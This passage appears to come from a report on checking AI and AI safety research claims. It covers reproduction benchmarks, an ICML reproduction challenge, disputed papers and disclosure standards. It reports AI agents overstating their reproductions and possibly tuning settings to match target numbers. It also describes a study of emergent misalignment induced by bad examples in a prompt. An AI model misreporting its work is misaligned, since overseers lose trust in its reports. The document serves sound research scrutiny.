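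Their finding about data is more believable. In five cases the dataset online did not match the one described in the paper, and in four the authors had not explained how they split the data between training and testing. None of these attempts to rebuild the results succeeded. An outsider can sometimes find a missing setting by trying several, but guessing which data somebody used is much harder.

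Gundersen and colleagues report that three earlier teams succeeded in rerunning shared code for only 25%, 26% and 32% of the papers they tried. Those rates are closer to the audit of machine-learning security papers, where a fifth of the artifacts reproduced their results, than to 86%. The 86% is probably higher partly because Gundersen and colleagues allowed 40 hours for each paper, wrote missing parts of the code themselves and counted partial successes.

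### Handing the work to AI agents

Forty hours of a specialist's time is too much to spend on every doubtful preprint. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this work instead. The benchmark, published in September 2026, consists of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

For each paper, they decided in advance what the agent had to achieve. They picked the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim, wrote down the published result and set how far the agent's result could differ from it. For a paper presenting a method for adapting a model that connects images with text, the target is 79.42% accuracy in classifying satellite images in one particular set-up. Fixing the target beforehand prevents anyone from declaring success on whichever experiment happened to work.

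They also gave each attempt a computing budget of up to 96 hours on an H100, a chip commonly used for AI. They could take the time estimate directly from the paper in only 20 out of 100 cases and had to work it out for the rest.

The papers fall into three tiers according to what their authors released. In the Run tier, authors released the code, data and trained model, so the agent only has to run an evaluation. In the Retrain tier, they released no trained model, so the agent has to train one first. In the Reimplement tier, they released no code, so the agent has to write it from the paper. Every agent got one attempt at each paper.

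| Tier | Papers | Best agent | Papers it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) |
| Retrain | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 (27%) |
| Reimplement | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 (15%) |

The two other agents were Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Together, the four agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on four papers (12%) in the Reimplement tier, and the drop from 41% is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the Run and Retrain tiers could be due to chance.

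A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the attempts by tracing each number back to the run that produced it. It gave no credit for numbers that an agent had copied from the paper. Human graders scored the same attempts without seeing the model's scores. The model's judgments of which results were reproduced matched theirs fairly well (an F1 score of 0.82).

The agents' reports had to be checked because they were often wrong. The agents reported 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 when it had 10, so at least 33 of its claims were wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 when it had 27. Anyone who says that an agent reproduced a preprint's result, or could not, therefore needs to show the logs.

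The falling success rates do not prove that missing code causes failure, since each tier contains different papers. Authors may be less likely to release code when the method is complicated or the result is shaky. Researchers could separate these causes by hiding the code for the Run papers and asking the same agents to rebuild the results. The drop in success would measure the value of the code alone. If papers with no released code did even worse, that would suggest they have other problems.

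Older benchmarks cover parts of this range. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun released code that is known to work, and Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have nearly solved it. In PaperBench, agents have to rebuild 20 papers from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, without the authors' code, and graders give partial credit for thousands of small steps. When PaperBench launched in 2025, the best agent tested scored 21%. Each benchmark deliberately gives agents the same kind of materials for every paper, so neither measures how well agents do with whatever authors happened to release.

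### Why an agent's failure says little about a paper

An agent that fails to reproduce a result has usually not tested it. Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to classify each attempt, and it labelled 299 of the unsuccessful ones. The agent ran the right experiment and got a number outside the tolerance in only 76 of these, and something went wrong earlier in the other 223. The most common error, in 63 attempts, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Other agents ran the wrong experiment, evaluated the wrong model or could not install the software.

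Even the 76 are hard to interpret. Nobody has reproduced these papers by hand on the same computers, so the gap could come from the agent, randomness in training, different hardware or a mistake in the paper. For seven papers, the authors' released files gave a different setting from the text, so an agent could follow one faithfully and contradict the other.

The agents also gave up early. Unsuccessful attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget. For the papers with the largest budgets, the agents used only 6% and succeeded once in 48 attempts. When an agent stops with most of its budget left, its failure is usually weak evidence that the result is wrong.

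The agents made only one attempt per paper, so the results don't show how often a second try would have worked. The team also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money, so stronger agents would probably do better. But the agents may have seen some of the released code during training, which would make them look more capable than they are.

An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against it, as the bound used earlier for missing code shows. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed on 20 of the 34 papers in the Run tier. If it fails on sound papers at about that rate, a failure multiplies the odds against a claim by at most 1/0.59, or 1.7, and belief falls from 50% to no lower than 37%. In the Reimplement tier, even the best agent failed on 28 of 33 papers, so the ratio is at most 1.18 and belief falls no lower than 46%. Agents presumably fail slightly less often on sound papers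 than on the average paper, so belief could fall somewhat further in both tiers, but a single failure without the code is still almost worthless as evidence.

A successful reproduction is more informative than a failed one, especially when the agent wrote the code itself. But an agent can read the target number in the paper and could keep adjusting its settings until its result matches, so someone should check how many versions it tried.

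An attempt costs about $12 on average, so it makes sense to have an agent try to rebuild a preprint's results and to take a confirmed success seriously. This will not work for every safety paper. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that depend on paid services, as most experiments on commercial chatbots do.

### How many recent papers release code

While choosing their 100 papers, Salunkhe and colleagues collected newer figures on what authors release. They had a language model examine 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers that were also on arXiv, and it could fully verify the released material for 687. Of these, 33% belonged in the Run tier, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. The rest were not empirical or had material that outsiders could not get.

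If only 13% of sound papers lack code, its absence could in principle be strong evidence against a paper. The likelihood ratio could be as high as 7.7, compared with a maximum of 1.67 for the older security papers, and belief that a paper is sound could fall from 50% to 12%. But the true figure may well be higher than 13%, because papers without a clear code release were probably harder to verify. If all 313 unverified papers lacked code, about 40% of the whole sample would lack it, and the highest possible ratio would be 2.5. The only measured ratio is still Raff's 1.22, which comes from papers published when fewer authors were expected to share code.

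These papers had also passed peer review at a conference that asks authors about their code, and there is no comparable figure for unreviewed preprints.

### 2,226 papers in nineteen days

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site alphaXiv invited the public to reproduce papers from that year's ICML with coding agents. Hugging Face's instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, set the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at the conference. Participants published a logbook for each attempt, and Hugging Face used an automated judge to decide which claims were verified.

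According to a published summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The organisers had extracted 35,908 claims from those papers.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Independent teams got conflicting results | 242 (11%) |

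These categories overlap, and the summary does not separate falsified claims from contested ones. Many other claims remained undecided because material was missing or participants ran only a small version of the experiment.

The judge's errors alone could produce the 23% figure, so it doesn't show that 23% of ICML papers contain false claims. With about 16 claims per paper, all of them true, a judge that looked at each claim once and wrongly marked 1.6% as falsified or contested would still leave 23% of the papers with at least one such mark. The 51% needs the same caution, since one minor claim out of 16 could put a paper in that group.

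People who reviewed the claimed falsifications found that some were wrong. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers told the judge not to trust participants' assessments of their own work and rechecked every claimed falsification. The 242 papers with conflicting results also show how much a verdict can depend on who made the attempt.

The scoring rules may have encouraged participants to reach a verdict too soon. Hugging Face gave two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, one for a small-scale reproduction and none for anything else. Equal points for both verdicts removed the usual incentive to confirm a result, and there was a separate prize for the best falsification. But participants got no points for honestly reporting that a claim could not be settled.

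A reply to a post by ProCreations, who came second, breaks down the score of the winner, who submitted 363 logbooks, or about 19 a day. The judge marked 1,770 of the winner's claims as verified, 160 as falsified and only 8 as inconclusive. These counts add up exactly to the winner's published score. Human auditors have found that more than half of security artifacts don't run, so it is surprising that one person's agents could settle over 99% of the claims they examined. Newer papers may have better code, but the judge may also have accepted weak evidence.

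Other participants were more cautious about their results. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, examined a paper about making language models handle long texts more efficiently. According to the logbook, the test used a different model on ten maths problems, with two attempts at each. The participant labelled this small-scale and did not count any claim as fully verified. The label was right, because a model's score on ten maths problems is almost no evidence about a new way of handling long texts.

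The rules also let participants replace a paper's commercial model with a similar open one and still count the result as a full reproduction, as long as they explained the choice. This kept costs down, but a failed reproduction may then be due to the change of model, since even two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave very different results in the key-extraction tests.

Despite these weaknesses, participants in the challenge found real mistakes. Reviewers confirmed an error in a theorem about robustness. In another case, counterexamples appeared only when an experiment ran longer than the authors had run it. One paper's code optimised a different quantity from the one in its theory. In another, padding tokens, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, had distorted the evaluation. Some authors confirmed the reported problems and began to correct their papers.

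In each of these cases, somebody found a specific cause that the authors and other readers could check for themselves, which is far better evidence than a number that failed to match. If a critic can point to the line of code where padding tokens enter the score, it matters little whether the critic is an expert, a beginner or an agent with a poor track record.

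## Cases of AI risk and safety claims that outsiders tried to check

In the ICML challenge, the strongest cases against papers came from participants who found the exact cause of an error. Other critics have done the same for several prominent claims about what AI does or might do. Sometimes they needed new experiments, but surprisingly often the published text was enough.

Cases like these show how errors arise and come to light, but not how common they are, because people usually check a paper this closely only when it is prominent and somebody already doubts it. Few people also write up a check that found nothing wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, collected disputed machine-learning papers and warn that some of their observations come from anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence on critiques of published work is so scarce.

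### Ransomware gangs and AI

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper dated 10 April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed that AI was behind most ransomware attacks. The subtitle is "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", but the body makes the weaker claim that 80.83% of recorded attacks came from gangs that use AI. Two of the four authors belonged to a cybersecurity group at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a security company.

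If a gang once used a chatbot to polish a ransom note, all of its attacks would count towards the 80.83%, including those it carried out without AI. But in September, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a security news site that AI had powered the attacks themselves.

The team had published the number of attacks by each gang, with footnotes. Security researchers began to criticise the paper publicly in late October. Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, argued from records of real incidents that attackers still get in by familiar means, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody has updated. These records are good evidence of how attacks begin, but they don't show whether the gangs use AI at a later stage. More damagingly, Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers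 80% of ransomware*, pointed out that the paper cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, none of which mention AI.

According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics also couldn't tell how the team had decided that AI played a part in the attacks. MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave its blog post on the subject a more neutral title.

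Siegel and colleagues list what they call the top ten AI-associated gangs. In April, a reader could have found the worst problem by adding up a column of figures.

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Source in the footnote to the gang's name |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Play | 340 | None; left out of the 80.83% |
| Akira | 314 | Web page warning of AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
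| Medusa | 199 | None; left out of the 80.83% |
| BlackBasta | 189 | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Company blog post on detecting Cactus |
| DragonForce | 84 | Web page about one attack |
| Funksec | 74 | Report on a gang "powered by AI" |
| Sum | 2,811 | |

The paper also gives 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware events. The ten gangs account for all 2,811, so the total cannot include attacks by anyone else. Without Play and Medusa, the sum is 2,272, which is 80.83% of 2,811. The famous percentage is therefore eight gangs' share of the ten gangs' attacks. Elsewhere, Siegel and colleagues write that the ten gangs carried out almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If that is right, the eight gangs carried out about 65% of all attacks, and that figure still includes their attacks whether or not they used AI.

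The footnotes are also quick to check. The four gangs with a CISA advisory account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or 75%. The page about Akira contains a prediction for 2025, which is not evidence about 2024. Only the report on Funksec has a title that describes the gang as already using AI, and Funksec's 74 attacks are 2.6% of the total. Titles can mislead, and the paper cites two more general sources on criminals' use of AI, so other gangs on the list may well have used it. But Siegel and colleagues also list WannaCry and NotPetya, malware from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks, which suggests that they applied the label loosely.

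A reader could have found out in ten minutes that the paper did not measure how many attacks used AI. The true share could be high or low, and the paper's withdrawal is not evidence either way. Two of the authors worked for a company that sells security, and readers who couldn't see how the gangs were classified had good reason to consider that.

### An AI tool in a materials laboratory

This kind of arithmetic would have helped much less in checking a preprint by an MIT doctoral student in economics, which the university disavowed in May 2025. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large American company that randomly chose which teams would first get an AI tool that suggests new materials. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more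 patents, and the output of the best researchers nearly doubled.

Toner-Rodgers gave a long account of the data, the methods and a survey of the scientists, but did not name the company, so readers couldn't ask it whether the experiment had taken place.

Most of the paper's numbers are consistent. For example, 1,018 scientists logging an average of 7.8 activities a week for four years would produce about 1.65 million entries, and the paper gives "more than 1.6 million". But a close check turns up mistakes. The text puts 404, 419 and 195 scientists in the three groups that received the tool in turn, while the team counts and average team sizes in a table are possible only with 403, 419 and 196. Both sets add up to 1,018, so one person seems to be in the first group in the text and the third in the table.

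The same table contains a larger error. Its last column is supposed to show that the three groups were alike at the start. It gives the largest normalized difference between any two groups, which is the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread within them. In the second group 34% of the scientists worked on metals, and in the third 20% did. For a yes-or-no trait with share p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the calculation is:

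(0.34 − 0.20) / √((0.34 × 0.66 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 2) = 0.32

The table has 0.04. A gap of 14 points could still be due to chance when a company assigns whole teams at random, so the error doesn't refute the experiment. A reader who found these mistakes would have had reason to doubt the author's care, but not the source of the data.

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, compared Toner-Rodgers's account with what he knew about the industry. According to Dugan and Lahart's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, he thought the tool sounded too good to date from 2022, as claimed. He knew of only two American materials companies with large numbers of scientists, and he wondered why either would keep such a success secret. In January 2025 he wrote to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked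 in a footnote.

Dugan and Lahart also obtained two earlier drafts. Between April and September 2024, the reported number of teams fell from 421 to 221, and the share of idea generation taken over by the AI tool fell from more than three-quarters to 57%. Drafts often change for good reasons, such as a new rule about which teams to include, but an author should be able to explain a change of this size. Because arXiv keeps earlier versions of papers, readers can often make the same comparison for revised preprints.

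Acemoglu and Autor took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in February. On 16 May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the veracity of the research. It gave no details, citing student privacy laws. MIT had told the author to withdraw the paper from arXiv, and when he didn't, it asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. arXiv did so on 20 May.

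Dugan and Lahart report that Toner-Rodgers privately told other students that the data were real, but that he had faked an agreement to use them after the company wanted to pull out. He did not answer the reporters' messages.

The public can't check either account. MIT's statement is still strong evidence against relying on the paper, because a university has little reason to disown a sound and much-admired study by one of its own students, and its committee could ask for material that readers never saw. But outsiders can't tell from the statement which parts of the paper were wrong.

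Before any of this happened, a careful reader could have concluded that the 44% figure depended entirely on one person's word. The famous names in the footnote added less support than they seemed to, because people whom an author thanks have often commented on a draft or a talk without necessarily seeing the raw data.

### A formula that anyone could test

Readers can usually check a mathematical claim from the text alone, but errors in such claims can still survive for years. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI that later researchers treated as a foundation for training language models on human judgments.

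The error concerns best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to the same request, a second model scores them, and the user gets only the answer with the highest score. Researchers want to know how far this moves the system from its ordinary behaviour, because if the selection is too strong, it may favour answers that score well without being good. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Stiennon and colleagues used this formula:

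KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Other researchers then used the formula, including some studying what happens when a system is optimized too strongly for its score. Beirami and colleagues, and also Mroueh, later showed that the formula gives only an upper limit and that the true value can be well below it.

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, which are equally likely, and the scorer always prefers the first. With n = 16, the probability that the user gets the first answer rises from one half to nearly one, so the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 1.84, and its result keeps growing with n, while the true value in this example can never exceed 0.69.

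The formula is almost exact when a model rarely gives the same answer twice. That is probably true of long summaries, so the mistake may have had little effect on the original paper's results. It would have a larger effect in a study of one-word answers. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to redo the affected studies with the correct value, so we can still only guess how much the mistake changed their results.

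Peer review doesn't reliably catch mistakes in proofs. In *Privacy for Free*, which won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022, Dong and colleagues claimed that data condensation, which replaces a large training set with a small artificial one, could produce models that were both accurate and private. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Carlini and others tested the method and found it no more private than a naive alternative, and also argued that the proof assumed something stronger than the result it was supposed to establish. Readers can check the second objection without code, and if it is right, the theorem adds no support for the method, however well the paper documents its experiments.

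Most readers of a safety preprint can try a formula on a case small enough to solve by hand, though few will work through every proof. This is worth doing whenever the paper's main numbers depend on the formula.

### A warning about models trained on their own output

In other disputes, the authors and their critics agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about what follows from it. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* that as AI-written text spreads and developers train new models on it, the models would get worse quickly and drastically, which researchers call model collapse. Other researchers gave the same warning in several conference papers.

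Three later papers, which Schaeffer and colleagues cite, traced the warning to the original experiments' assumption that each new model learns only from the output of the model before it. When the critics trained models on a mixture of real and artificial data instead, the models got little or no worse.

A toy example shows why this matters so much. Suppose a "model" is just an estimate of the average of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. The first model estimates the average from 100 real values. It then generates 100 new values around its estimate, and the second model uses only those. Each later model does the same with the values from the model before it. Each generation adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the earlier errors. After 100 generations, the typical error is 0.1 × √100, or 1, as large as the spread of the original data.

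Now suppose that each model uses all the values produced so far, including the 100 real ones. The tenth batch is then a tenth of the data, so its error counts for a tenth as much, and the hundredth batch's error counts for a hundredth. The typical error after 100 generations is about 0.13, and it would never exceed 0.13. Language models are far more complicated, but their errors build up when earlier data is discarded and nearly stop growing when it is kept, for the same reason.

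Both sets of experiments can therefore be right. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the pessimistic conclusion follows from the original assumption but call the assumption unrealistic, comparing it to discarding the whole internet before training the next GPT. They are not neutral, since Gerstgrasser, Kazdan and Donoho, who co-wrote *Position*, also wrote or helped to write the critical papers. Still, developers already have the older human-written text and no obvious reason to delete it.

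A careful reader could have seen the limits of the warning without rerunning anything. The original authors stated their assumption, so the reader could have asked what data each generation of models was trained on and whether any developer would choose the same data. Reproducing the experiments would have confirmed the published numbers but not shown whether the assumption was realistic.

### Emergent misalignment with released data

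Some claims hold up, at least in part, when other people test them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues later reported that bad examples in a model's prompt can have the same effect without this training.

Researchers in this area have released the questions they use and several sets of deliberately bad advice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, used both to test the claim about prompts. They put eight examples of either risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports into the prompt of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Then they asked it 64 questions from the earlier studies and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, score the replies. They did this with ten different sets of examples for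 each subject.

The effect appeared only when the prompt presented the bad advice as sample answers for the model to imitate. The share of misaligned replies was then about 30 percentage points higher for finance and 32 points higher for sports than when the same text appeared as documents to consult, where the rate was below 1%. For each subject, the difference was in the same direction in all ten sets, which would happen by chance in only 2 out of 1,024 cases.

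The team then checked whether this result could be misleading. Some of the 64 questions are about money or physical danger, so a model might just be staying on topic. On the 35 questions unrelated to either, 28.6% of replies were still misaligned with finance examples and 31.4% with sports examples, compared with just over 1% with documents. Liu and colleagues also tried 35 new questions and four new prompt layouts, and the gap was even larger. People who did not know which prompt had produced which reply checked 320 replies. They found that the judge had missed about 15% of the misaligned ones and had rarely marked a harmless one as misaligned, so the published rates are, if anything, slightly low.

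In xAI's Grok 4.1 the gap was smaller, about 11 points for financial advice, and several other models had no gap. So bad examples in a prompt can affect answers on unrelated subjects in some models, but apparently not in others. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the original training experiment, so their results do not test its findings. Their paper is also a preprint, but it links to their code and data.

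Liu and colleagues found that adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate from 0% to 68% when the bad advice was presented as documents, and from 3.9% to 52.3% when it was presented as a log of earlier answers. Without that one instruction, a team that checked the claim by pasting the bad advice into the prompt as reference material would have found almost nothing, and might have announced that the finding did not replicate.

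Before the new experiments, a careful reader could have said that the claim was easy to test, because the materials were public, and that it applied only to the models already tested. Liu and colleagues handled the second problem well by recording the date of each run and saving the raw outputs, so anyone who later gets a different answer from Gemini can at least compare it with the old ones.

### What it takes to check a safety paper

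On a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, one researcher described checking a well-received safety paper and finding it mostly false. According to the researcher, its statistics looked good only because of a very specific evaluation set-up. The researcher and some colleagues were also having trouble replicating several other popular papers.

This is one person's testimony, and the researcher declined to name the paper when others asked, so nobody else can examine the set-up or hear the authors' side. That makes the accusation as hard to check as the worst preprints. One commenter asked whether the researcher had written to the authors about missing details, which was a sensible question because authors' answers made so much difference to Raff's attempts. Another commenter agreed that many safety papers don't replicate well, but added that many others "only sort of replicate",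 and that whether this matters depends on what the authors had claimed.

The most useful part of the post is its cost estimate. The researcher thought a fairly junior person could find out how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year. If that money paid for three people who each spent 1,500 hours a year on checks, they could cover 180 papers at 25 hours each, for about $1,100 a paper.

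That is probably too hopeful for papers without code, since Gundersen and colleagues failed to reproduce most of the ones they tried, even though they allowed more time. But checking how solid a result is can take much less work than reproducing it. Checking the ransomware figure took a few minutes, and one small example is enough to check the formula for best-of-n sampling. A team could start with such checks and save its long reproduction attempts for the papers that pass.

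Someone else on the forum thought they would probably give at least $100,000 in a year to a competent organisation that replicated important safety papers. Another person offered $500 for a single replication, half for an honest attempt and half if a third party agreed that the paper had failed. The second half is a questionable incentive because it pays the checker more for finding a failure. Paying the same amount for either verdict, or for an honest "could not tell", would be fairer.

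Paid checkers would be most useful for experiments on commercial chatbots, because these experiments cost money to repeat. They often depend on a judge model to score the answers, so someone also has to read a sample of the answers and check the scores. Liu and colleagues did this for their own work, and an outsider could do the same for any safety paper published with its raw outputs.

Even a successful check may not reach many readers. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest machine-learning conferences have no general process for correcting accepted papers. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because the comparison used a badly tuned version of the standard one. He described this on Twitter but never wrote it up, because he thought the field would not value such a paper. One of Doc2Vec's two authors has publicly said that the other's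 results for the method, which represents documents as lists of numbers, were not reproducible. The paper has nearly 14,000 citations, and readers have to piece together what happened from scattered online comments.

Formal critiques also get little attention. One in the online journal *Distill* has about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. Schaeffer and colleagues want the big conferences to open a peer-reviewed track for refutations and critiques, so that a challenge carries the same authority as the original work. Until such a track exists, the lack of a correction on a paper's official page is very weak evidence that nobody has found a mistake. Someone who plans to rely on a preprint should search for its title on forums, blogs and social media, and check its code repository, if it has one, for reported problems.

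## Methods withheld on purpose, and what can stand in for publication

Critics could check most of the claims in the last section because the authors had published at least a table with footnotes. Other authors withhold part of their method on purpose, and they may be right to. But a good reason for secrecy may apply to only some parts of a method, so readers need to work out which ones.

### What each reason covers

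| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What authors can usually publish anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Details would help attackers | Working prompts, harmful answers, dangerous test questions | Number of requests and runs, model version, judge, scoring rule, margins of error, number of failed variants |
| Data is personal | Names, raw conversations, rare combinations of traits | Number of people, how the authors recruited them, scoring rule, totals for large groups |
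| Data or code belongs to a company | The files | Size and origin of the data, how the authors selected and split it, all results |
| Model is unreleased | Weights and training details | A label for the version, test dates, prompts, settings, a sample of outputs |
| A vulnerability has no fix yet | The flaw, the product's name and perhaps the success rate | The fact that something is missing, whom the authors have told, the planned release date |

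If the role-play preprint withholds the wording of its attack and the chatbot's harmful answers, it can still report how many wordings the researchers tried before settling on this one. Outsiders couldn't rerun the attack, but they would know whether 62% was the only result or the best of twenty, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from that count. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies keep manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols, side-effect data and statistical analysis plans.

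Unfixed vulnerabilities are the hardest case. Even a success rate can be dangerous if attackers can learn from it which product to look at, so researchers may have to withhold nearly everything. They can publish once the company fixes the flaw, whereas instructions for making a weapon may stay dangerous permanently.

People who write tests for AI models also have reason to withhold their questions, because later models may train on published ones and score well from memory. That risk justifies keeping most of the questions private, but publishing one example does little harm.

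### What companies leave out

Few tests have a better case for secrecy than those of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked how the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro described such tests against STREAM, a standard for model reports that the three researchers had all helped to write. The reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available.

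For 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full, so most of the criteria can be met in a published report. But no single report came close to meeting that many for any one test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, and the Gemini report never met more than 5 for any test.

All three companies used some version of the same virology test. The Gemini report gave margins of error but no human scores for comparison, and the other two did the reverse. If one company can publish a figure without helping anyone make a weapon, danger is unlikely to be why another left it out.

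No report met the remaining seven criteria, which include giving an example question, fully describing how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and stating what result would have shown the company's conclusions to be wrong. An example question could contain dangerous details, and the testers' methods may be commercially valuable. But a company can state what result would have shown its conclusions to be wrong without revealing anything dangerous or commercially valuable.

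The virology test also shows why authors should always publish the scoring rule. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later tried both models on a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Because OpenAI had stated the format, Reed and colleagues could suggest that the results differed because the easier version no longer separated good models.

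The Claude report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required facts or planning, but they could work out how precise the scores were. With 33 questions, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

### Models that change or disappear

Part of a method can also become unavailable without anyone deciding to withhold it. When a company changes or retires a commercial chatbot, outsiders can no longer rerun experiments on it and must rely on the outputs the authors saved.

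That record needs to contain every output, including refusals and nonsense. Liu and colleagues tested whether bad advice in a prompt makes a model misbehave on other subjects. They kept incoherent replies in their total and counted them as not misaligned. If they had dropped those replies, the rate of misaligned answers could have risen simply because the model produced more nonsense. They also had a second judge model score the saved replies, and the gap between the two kinds of prompt remained. Anyone with the saved replies could rescore them after Google retires the model.

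Saved outputs let an outsider recount and rescore the results, but they don't prove that the named model produced them or that the authors kept them all. While the model is still available, an outsider with access can rerun a small random sample of the prompts and see whether the answers look similar.

### Redactions, hashes and private access

A redacted example shows readers what kind of task a test sets. The example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* blacks out the pathogen, the trait in question and every step of the answer. A reader can still see that the question asks for a full laboratory protocol, roughly how long a good answer is, and that the difficulty is about average for the test. But whoever writes a report chooses its example, so the example proves nothing about the other questions. For full marks, STREAM requires the report to say whether the example is typical, which at least gives an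 inspector a claim to check later.

A hash can show that authors have not changed a file since a given date. It is a short string calculated from the file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the string has 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the string to a long file, so the role-play authors could print the hash of their 100 requests in the preprint and keep the requests private. Anyone they later show the file to can recalculate the hash and confirm that these are the requests the authors had when they posted the preprint.

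A published hash of a withheld file doesn't show that the authors used the file, or that it was the only one they hashed. They could publish the hashes of twenty sets of requests and later reveal only the set that gave the best result. A hash also doesn't hide very short files well. If the file contained only the number of successes out of 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible numbers and see which one matched, so authors have to add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

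Hashes can also stop authors from picking convenient test items. When Liu and colleagues needed 35 new questions, they first decided which ones to exclude, then used a public rule based on SHA-256 to choose from the rest. Such a rule might hash every question and take those whose hashes come first in alphabetical order. Because this order is unrelated to the questions' meaning, the authors can't steer the choice unless they try several rules and keep the one they like.

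Authors can also share the withheld material with a few trusted researchers. If those researchers rerun the attack and publish their count, readers have nearly as much reason to believe the result as they would after a public reproduction. If the researchers only receive the file, readers learn only that it exists. STREAM accounts for this difference by letting a company leave sensitive details out of its report without losing marks only if an independent party has received them and makes a statement about them.

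### Reporting on the inspectors

Readers who rely on an inspector need details of the inspection. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists six things that a report on an AI evaluation should disclose: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work.

Twenty reports from 2023 to early 2025 were scored on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for full information. They averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Thirteen gave no information on access, and 17 gave none on selection and payment. These two items matter most when readers can't see the evidence, because an evaluator who saw only what the company chose to show may have missed the problem.

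Secrecy doesn't explain these gaps very well. Four of the reports came from Google DeepMind, and their average scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. The two lowest scores were for Gemma 2, a model that anyone can download, and the two highest were for the company's closed Gemini models.

Neither standard measures the quality of an evaluation. STREAM acknowledges that a company could run a useless test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. Staufer and colleagues would likewise give full marks to a report that openly states that nobody reviewed it and explains why. Both standards help readers notice a bad evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) takes the same approach on a larger scale, with a tool that checks 101,843 results from 5,816 models for missing information.

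### Navaie's four levels of disclosure

Navaie arranges several of these substitutes in a "disclosure ladder" for safety research. The last column applies each level to the role-play preprint.

| Level | What the authors release | Role-play example |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation software, overall results and a summary of known uncertainties | Everything, including the wording of the attack |
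| L1: public with redactions | The same, but without dangerous prompts, weights or attack details, and with a recorded reason | Everything except the wording and the harmful answers |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who agree to terms | Two other laboratories receive the wording |
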